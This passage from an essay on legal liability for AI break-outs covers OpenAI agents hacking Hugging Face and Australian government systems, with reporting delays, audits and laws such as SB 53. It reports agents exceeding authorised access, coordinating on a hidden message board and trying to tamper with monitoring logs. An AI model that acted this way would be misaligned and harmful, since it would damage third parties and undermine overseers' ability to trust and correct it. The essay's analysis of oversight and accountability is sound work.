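OpenAI's staff had therefore detected much of the problem before any agent attacked Hugging Face. According to the technical report, responders came across the message board on 27 June, but in early July the incident-response leaders still did not know about it or what it meant that agents were communicating. Such under-reporting inside a company can happen without anyone hiding anything. A law that required knowledge for liability would not cover a leader whom nobody had told. Under a diligence standard, a court could ask why an important finding had not reached her in eight days.

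The decision of 27 June is hard to judge fairly. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to carry out attacks, so the on-call staff may have seen the scanning as a noisy version of normal behaviour. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". The decision to resume testing on 7 July is easier to criticise, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over a system they were supposed to use only for downloading software.

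OpenAI's coding product also had a tool that might have helped, a second model that can review risky actions before the first model carries them out. OpenAI later tested this reviewer on runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A prosecutor might compare the reviewer to the wire cage in *Y. Hata*, an obvious precaution that the company took too late. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but a reviewer that only alerted staff would not have spoiled the measurement. How useful the reviewer would have been depends on how many harmless actions it also flags.

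An alert about its own systems finally led OpenAI to the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered its network, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research infrastructure, and responders began stopping the test within six hours. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems.

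By that point, Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI anyway. In the reporting model, *d* was close to one, so even a supervisor who cared only about penalties would have reported. OpenAI's speed in this case is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed.

### Nearly four weeks before Australia heard

The Medicare incident began when OpenAI, during internal training and evaluation, asked an experimental model about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Instead, it found a way into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

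OpenAI ran this work itself, so its own staff were responsible for watching the model. A safety lead who ordered a careful review of the logs from every hacking test would still have missed the incident, because it did not happen in a hacking test. OpenAI's staff had a general warning in May, when they saw agents reach the internet without permission, but they discovered this breach only in mid-August, while reviewing old runs because of Hugging Face.

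OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address on 10 September, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public on 23 September. Five days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

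Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Some of the cases were ambiguous. OpenAI's agents had also taken survey statistics from a reporting system of the Victorian health department, and OpenAI could not say whether outsiders were supposed to have access to them. Agents also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the data they did download appeared to be public. A supervisor could reasonably hesitate over whether to report either case. The Medicare case was much less ambiguous, because the model had retrieved credentials and internal files.

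If Kwon was right that Australia might not have found the breach, a supervisor who weighed only penalties would not have reported it. But OpenAI did report it, though late. Its managers may have felt obliged to, or may have thought the breach would become known anyway. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

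OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting. Kwon said it now notifies those affected even before it understands an incident, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Each organisation receives only the notices that concern it, so weak notices do not obscure serious ones the way weak bank reports do. A single AI regulator that received all the notices would have to sort the serious ones from the rest.

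Looking for old violations is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, which would come to over $180 million in a year. A safety lead cannot order a search like that unless she controls a very large budget. If a law made her liable for what the search would have revealed, a court would have to decide whether she was powerless to order it or should have asked for the money.

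### What internal auditors could check

Internal auditors work for a company but report directly to its board, so they can examine the safety lead's work and tell the directors about it without going through her. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of audit that internal auditors could carry out at a frontier developer. Model-level audits test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits test whether the surrounding controls, such as logging, monitoring and incident response, work in practice. Governance-level audits look at who makes safety decisions and how warnings reach them.

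All of the 2026 incidents involved failures at the system or governance level. A system-level auditor could have tried to reach the internet from Irregular's test environment. A governance-level auditor could have traced the 27 June alert up from the on-call staff and found where it stopped. In the Medicare case, the governance-level auditor could have asked whether anyone was watching models that worked on ordinary research questions.

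Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that outside checks largely ignored the risks of using models internally before release. All of these incidents occurred at that stage. They also named Irregular among the outside evaluators that provide assurance, so auditors would need to examine a developer's evaluators as well as the developer.

Gomez and colleagues expected system-level and governance-level audits to cost less than model-level ones and to stay valid for longer, because controls change more slowly than models. But a yearly audit could easily have come at the wrong time. Only 46 days passed between 26 May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed unauthorised internet access, and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. A one-day audit on a random date each year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly audit about an even chance. Gomez and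 colleagues also discussed continuous audits and rapid reviews at short notice. Either would have suited this case better, particularly if an alert like the one on 27 June had automatically led to a review.

An internal auditor also faces some of the same difficulties as the safety lead. Gomez and colleagues cited earlier work by Schuett, who warned that such auditors would need rare technical skills, might slow releases and could struggle to stay independent in founder-run companies. An auditor without those skills might confirm that a procedure for handling alerts exists but never test it, which would be another form of performative monitoring.

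### What outside auditors could verify

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that some had tried to tamper with logs (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had seen altered the logs its monitors rely on. A safety lead who reads logs needs to know whether agents have altered them, because even a diligent review could miss what an agent had erased.

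OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June were therefore mostly outside their investigation, and the decision to restart testing on 7 July was at the very edge of it. The two organisations independently examined what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff missed comes from OpenAI.

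Besides objecting to the dates, readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the investigators could not question the model chiefly responsible, that OpenAI could redact their report, and that they had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. In one case, such a model failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data, and argued that a limited outside report was much better than none.

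Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had proposed more demanding audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, including how a company uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They could change the scope of an audit as problems emerged, and a serious incident would lead to a new review. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

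The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

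An auditor at the second level could verify many of the claims that developers made after the incidents. For example, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and that an alarm goes off when a model uses the internet in a forbidden way. An auditor could set off the alarm with a harmless test and time how long the news took to reach someone with the authority to stop the run. That would test both detection and the internal reporting that failed in June. But the auditor could not be sure that OpenAI's list of past incidents was complete, because a company that wanted to hide an incident could withhold the relevant records.

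Brundage and colleagues feared that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and wanted a public body to oversee the auditors, much as the PCAOB does for accounting firms. They also wanted to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors and to pay auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat experiment supports both ideas, although assigning auditors at random would be difficult while few people have the skills. Some of the group work for organisations that already evaluate models for developers and might gain from a larger market for audits.

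METR has similarly asked developers to log all cases of misbehaving agents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### No known penalty for any manager

Neither the developers' reports nor the press accounts of the Australian hearing mention a fine, ban or prosecution of an individual manager over these incidents. A developer may have dismissed somebody or cut a bonus without announcing it. The legal steps they describe concern OpenAI as a company: the Alabama subpoena, the other states' requests to preserve documents, and Australia's consideration of whether the breach was illegal. The incidents therefore show how hard detection is at these developers, but not how a supervisor would behave if personally liable.

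Liability might have helped on 27 June. Someone who risked a personal fine would have had more reason to stop the test or to make sure senior managers knew about it. The same person would also have had a reason to stop many harmless tests, because ExploitGym probably produces a lot of alarming but harmless activity.

Personal liability could have done the most damage after the attack. OpenAI searched through months of old runs and found a breach that Australia had apparently not noticed. Managers who had supervised those runs and feared a fine would have had a reason to keep the search narrow, which is Arlen's perverse effect applied to individuals. Anthropic also found its three incidents because it chose to look. Managers would be less reluctant to order such reviews if there were a safe harbour for any violations found.

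Australia is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. A short deadline running from the day of discovery could have removed most of the four-week delay in the Medicare case. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach, or the three months when Anthropic's models could reach the internet and nobody checked.

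## Whom AI laws and bills hold liable

Some governments already require frontier developers to report serious AI incidents. Under these rules, a developer that fails to report one pays the fine, and its safety lead owes nothing unless another law makes them personally liable.

### Laws that fine the company

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models if they intentionally or negligently break their duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An individual can be a provider, but when a company develops a model, the provider is the company, not its managers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for one manager's negligence, while the manager would owe nothing under this provision.

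The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models deals more directly with individual roles. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to specify who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks it independently. They also agree to give these people suitable resources and not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. These assignments resemble the statements of responsibilities in British banks, but the Code sets no fines for the people named.

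California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. OpenAI said it was spending about that much every two days to search its old logs, so the fine alone would do little to persuade a company to start such a search.

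Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model copies another company's files through an open network connection, that may be neither, so the safety lead's company might have nothing to report. And because the deadline runs from discovery, it never starts if a developer doesn't read its logs.

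New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, so this deadline also depends on somebody at the company recognising the incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks and who report a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. These rules protect the engineer who wrote to the safety lead better than they protect the lead. The lead's employer could not dismiss her for making a protected report, but if another law made her personally liable, an authority could still use that report as evidence of her lapse.

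In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leaders of several of the biggest AI companies promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and could bring a case against a company that publicly promised audits but secretly skipped them.

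### A lawsuit against a chief executive

Older American laws can hold individuals liable, but they are poorly suited to AI break-outs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. A safety lead who never opened her logs could likewise argue that she did not know.

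A California statute now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and also Sam Altman, its chief executive, personally. Dickinson Wright describes the legal theory as consumer protection. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, and from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Being named in the suit does not make Altman liable, and he may contest his inclusion. If Florida won on its advertising claims, other chief executives would mainly learn to be careful about what they say in public, and would have less reason to find out whether anybody reads the logs.

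### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend parts of the hacking law to the companies and people that develop or operate AI agents, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement "reasonable safeguards" against hacking.

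A frontier developer could seldom deny that it had reason to know what its agent could do. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their models' capabilities when the models broke into other companies' systems. The dispute would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which makes the bill close to a diligence standard.

The words "reason to know" also make deliberate ignorance less useful to developers. A developer that skipped hacking tests could still be liable if the published abilities of similar models should have alerted it. But the condition does not cover ignorance of a particular break-out. A developer that left its logs unread would be liable for that only if a court decided that reading them was a reasonable safeguard.

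That decision would be difficult. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, as Krishnan reported. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A court could not reasonably expect a person to review everything an agent does, so it would have to judge how good the monitoring software was after that software had missed an incident.

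Just before announcing the bill, Hawley described a more lenient test for developers, writing that companies should be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If a misunderstanding with a contractor leaves a connection open, as happened in Anthropic's tests, and nobody at the developer is aware of the risk, the developer's conduct is probably not reckless. A court could still hold the developer liable under "reason to know" because nobody had tried the connection.

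Murphy said the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time". MeriTalk described the bill as holding developers and operators liable, but a frontier developer is a company, which cannot go to prison. Murphy's claim therefore depends on whether the bill's definition of a developer includes executives, or whether another rule makes them liable for the company's offence.

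Federal law treats anyone who aids a crime, or wilfully causes someone else to commit it, as having committed it. Prosecutors could use that rule against a chief executive who knew the safeguards were inadequate and ordered the test anyway, but it would be little help against one who merely should have known. John Park, a supermarket president, was convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine without proof that he knew of the violation. However, courts have mostly applied that doctrine to food, drug and environmental laws, and a defendant would surely object to its use for hacking. So unless the bill itself covers officers, a careless chief executive faces much less legal risk under it than Murphy suggested.

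Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that participants at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They also acknowledged that some criminal statutes require only recklessness. The objection is strongest against a prison term for negligence, which the bill's "reason to know" wording could allow if the bill does apply to individuals.

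### Rival bills and their prospects

The Hawley–Murphy bill was still a proposal in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

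In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a competing Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, the company would normally be liable for its negligence. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin had earlier introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that victims could sue developers over a defective design if they proved that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Developers could also be liable for failing to warn users, for breaking an express warranty, or under strict liability, which doesn't require fault.

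The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. An evaluator who finds unread logs has no lapse of her own to hide, so she has less reason than the safety lead to keep quiet. But if the developer can choose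 and pay its evaluators, they may become as lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

A narrower House bill, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would have developers report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it and let them add details later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Allowing an incomplete first report makes reporting easier and weakens the excuse OpenAI gave for its delay in Australia, that it needed more time to establish the facts. Doing so does not reduce the penalty for any lapse the report reveals.

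### Delaware's duty of oversight

Managers can also owe damages to their own company. Almost all the developers closest to the frontier are incorporated in Delaware, according to Stanford Law School, and Delaware's courts recognise a duty of oversight. Shareholders can enforce this duty by suing on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, not to the owner of the copied files.

The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors. The judge explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting violations to them. He approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

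In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. The case involved AmSouth, one of the American banks fined for not reporting suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though the system failed.

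Negligent oversight does not make a director liable because the court placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, which a director breaks by acting in bad faith. Delaware companies can adopt a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Under a diligence standard, AmSouth's directors might have had to show that their system was good as well as honestly intended.

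*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these lawsuits somewhat easier to bring. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks that are "mission critical". Safety could plausibly be mission critical for a frontier developer, but Stanford Law School notes that no court has yet held this for the self-improving systems it discusses.

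In 2023, a court extended the duty to officers in a case where McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources over a culture of sexual misconduct. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own areas and pass serious warnings to the board. If the safety lead is an officer, she could be liable for deliberately hiding her engineer's message from the directors, but probably not for carelessly leaving the logs unread. The ruling would not cover an employee below officer level.

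A Stanford Law School post applies these cases to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training that produces later versions of itself. Such a system could erase the records that connect its behaviour to anyone's decision. The post argues that a company which leaves out tamper-proof logs to save money has made a deliberate choice, which makes bad faith easier to argue. This argument is limited, because companies routinely make deliberate choices to use cheaper controls, and courts generally defer to them. The post concedes that a governance failure alone is not enough. Its strongest case is a board that went ahead without adequate controls after managers had specifically warned it.

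Under this standard, receiving a warning can expose a director to liability. Stanford Law School contrasts a board that never learned of its obligations under SB 53 with one that learned of them and ignored them, and finds bad faith only in the second. Directors therefore have some protection if nobody tells them about a problem, much as Haider would have been safer without the spreadsheets at MoneyGram. *Marchand* limits this protection, because a board with no channel for safety warnings can also be liable. A board may still satisfy the test if its safety committee meets often, even if the committee is told little.

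State AI laws fine only companies, but they could still expose managers to personal liability under Delaware law. Shareholders of SolarWinds sued its directors over the same attack that led to the case against Tim Brown. The Delaware courts dismissed the suit because the complaint did not show bad faith, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks when no law was broken. California's SB 53 turns some safety decisions into legal obligations, so a manager who knowingly lets the company ignore them could owe damages in Delaware. Delaware companies may indemnify a manager only if he acted in good faith, so he might have to pay those damages himself unless an insurer covered them.

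Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, agrees that nobody has tested Delaware's oversight rules on AI. He points out that it is harder to prove a manager broke her duty when the harm was unpredictable, but that harms already in litigation put managers on notice. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen a model leaving its test environment.

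Petrin also discusses a 2026 Australian case, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*. The judge said that directors cannot use the volume of information they receive as an excuse, and urged caution about using AI summaries in place of careful reading. A safety lead who let a model summarise 100,000 test runs would find that advice harder to follow, since no human team could read them all.

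Petrin expects personal fault to matter little in the long run, because harm from autonomous AI is increasingly hard to trace to one person's act or state of mind. Companies would owe a duty to use AI safely whether or not an individual made a mistake, and managers would mainly oversee systems and controls. The incidents that became public after he wrote do not yet fit that prediction well. They involved an untested connection and an alert that went no further than on-call staff, and an investigator with access to the company's records could find out who was responsible for each.

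### The case for making executives pay

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol, argues for personal liability from his own experience. Dietary supplements fall under the federal food and drug law that Park was convicted of violating. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he recalls that the threat of personal liability kept him awake at night, and says this was good because it made him worry about what his testing checklist had left out.

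He also objects that AI executives can make billions from a risky decision without risking anything themselves. Admati and colleagues modelled this problem, in which a manager's shares reward him for a violation. A fine on the company lowers the value of those shares, but a $1 million fine would barely lower it.

Tsetis says liability meant he heard about problems early. That is possible in a company whose founder wants to hear bad news, but the executives in the SolarWinds and MoneyGram cases had reasons to avoid written warnings. His commentary is one founder's recollection and does not compare Nutrafol with a similar company whose managers faced no such liability. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal could cost companies he partly owns, though he expects it to win them public trust.

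Tsetis proposes a narrower standard than the one he praises. He would punish leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems from regulators and the public. Most of these faults require knowledge, which Park's conviction did not. A chief executive who had never asked about the logs would escape liability for most of them, unless a court treated the neglect as underfunding. Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

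### Strict liability for the developer

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes to make the company pay without any proof of fault. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill for frontier developers whose models cause any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
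- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period. Victims and attorneys general could sue, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt.

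The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence. Strict liability avoids that problem because a court does not have to decide how carefully a safety lead should have read the logs. It also suits catastrophes better than small break-outs. Outsiders will notice 100 deaths anyway, so Arlen's perverse effect largely disappears and better monitoring mostly reduces what the developer expects to pay. The exception is a disaster that nobody can trace to the model without the developer's logs.

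None of the 2026 incidents described earlier came near the thresholds, so no developer would have had to pay under the bill. The bill could still encourage prevention if developers feared that a similar break-out would end in disaster. To use invented figures, if one break-out in 10,000 did $10 billion of damage, each break-out would add $1 million to the developer's expected liability. But if the developer could pay only $2 billion before it went bankrupt, each would add only $200,000. Compulsory insurance, which the panel Keith reported on also discussed, could restore some of the incentive.

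Petrin doubts that strict liability for all AI is justified, because the risks vary so much between uses. The institute's thresholds address much of that objection, but they leave ordinary hacking to other laws.

### What personal liability could cost

Strict company liability can avoid three problems that personal liability may cause. One is that skilled people may leave jobs that make them personally liable. A safety researcher can often move to a job building models instead of overseeing them, and she has the most reason to do so if she would be liable for tests she has no power to stop. Most British firms said they could still fill senior posts, but they were not competing for the small number of people who understand frontier models.

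The company may also make the safety lead a scapegoat, since her signature is on the log reviews and the executive who cut her budget may have signed nothing. Sullivan was convicted over the Uber breach, but prosecutors never charged his chief executive. Florida's lawsuit and Murphy's remarks are aimed at more senior people, who control budgets and release dates. A law could make this explicit by basing liability on the authority to stop a test instead of on job title, as *Park* based it on authority over warehouse sanitation.

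The hardest problem to avoid is that staff become guarded in what they write internally, and how serious this is depends on the fault standard. Under a rule like Tsetis's, a written warning may be the only proof that an executive knew of a danger, so the executive benefits if nobody writes one. SB 53 creates a similar risk for companies. It prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and a frank memo could defeat that defence. A diligence standard weakens the motive for silence because ignorance is a poor defence. Strict liability weakens it further because the company pays whether or not anybody warned it.

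| Law or proposal | Who is liable | Fault required | Treatment of those who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of the model | Intention or negligence | Employees have protection under EU whistleblower law |
| California's SB 53 | Large developer | Breach of a duty in the statute | Employers may not retaliate against covered staff |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators; also executives, according to Murphy | For developers, reason to know of hacking ability and no reasonable safeguards | No announced discount |
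| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer | Breach of a duty in the bill | Whistleblower protection |
| Delaware's oversight duty | Directors and officers | Bad faith | Officers who pass warnings to the board are safer |
| Tsetis's proposal | Executives | Mostly knowledge, including ignored warnings | Penalties for hiding problems, no stated discount |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developer | None, but only for catastrophes | No stated discount |

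Whistleblower rules protect employees from their employers, but none of these proposals clearly offers a liable supervisor a lower penalty for reporting her own lapse. This would matter most under the Hawley–Murphy bill, if it does reach individuals, because a prompt report of a break-out would also be evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. If a court would impose the same penalty whether she reported the break-out or an outsider discovered it, *K* equals *L* in the reporting model, and a supervisor who weighed only penalties would never report. Prosecutors can choose not to charge people who come forward, but she would have to decide whether to report before she knew if they would charge her.
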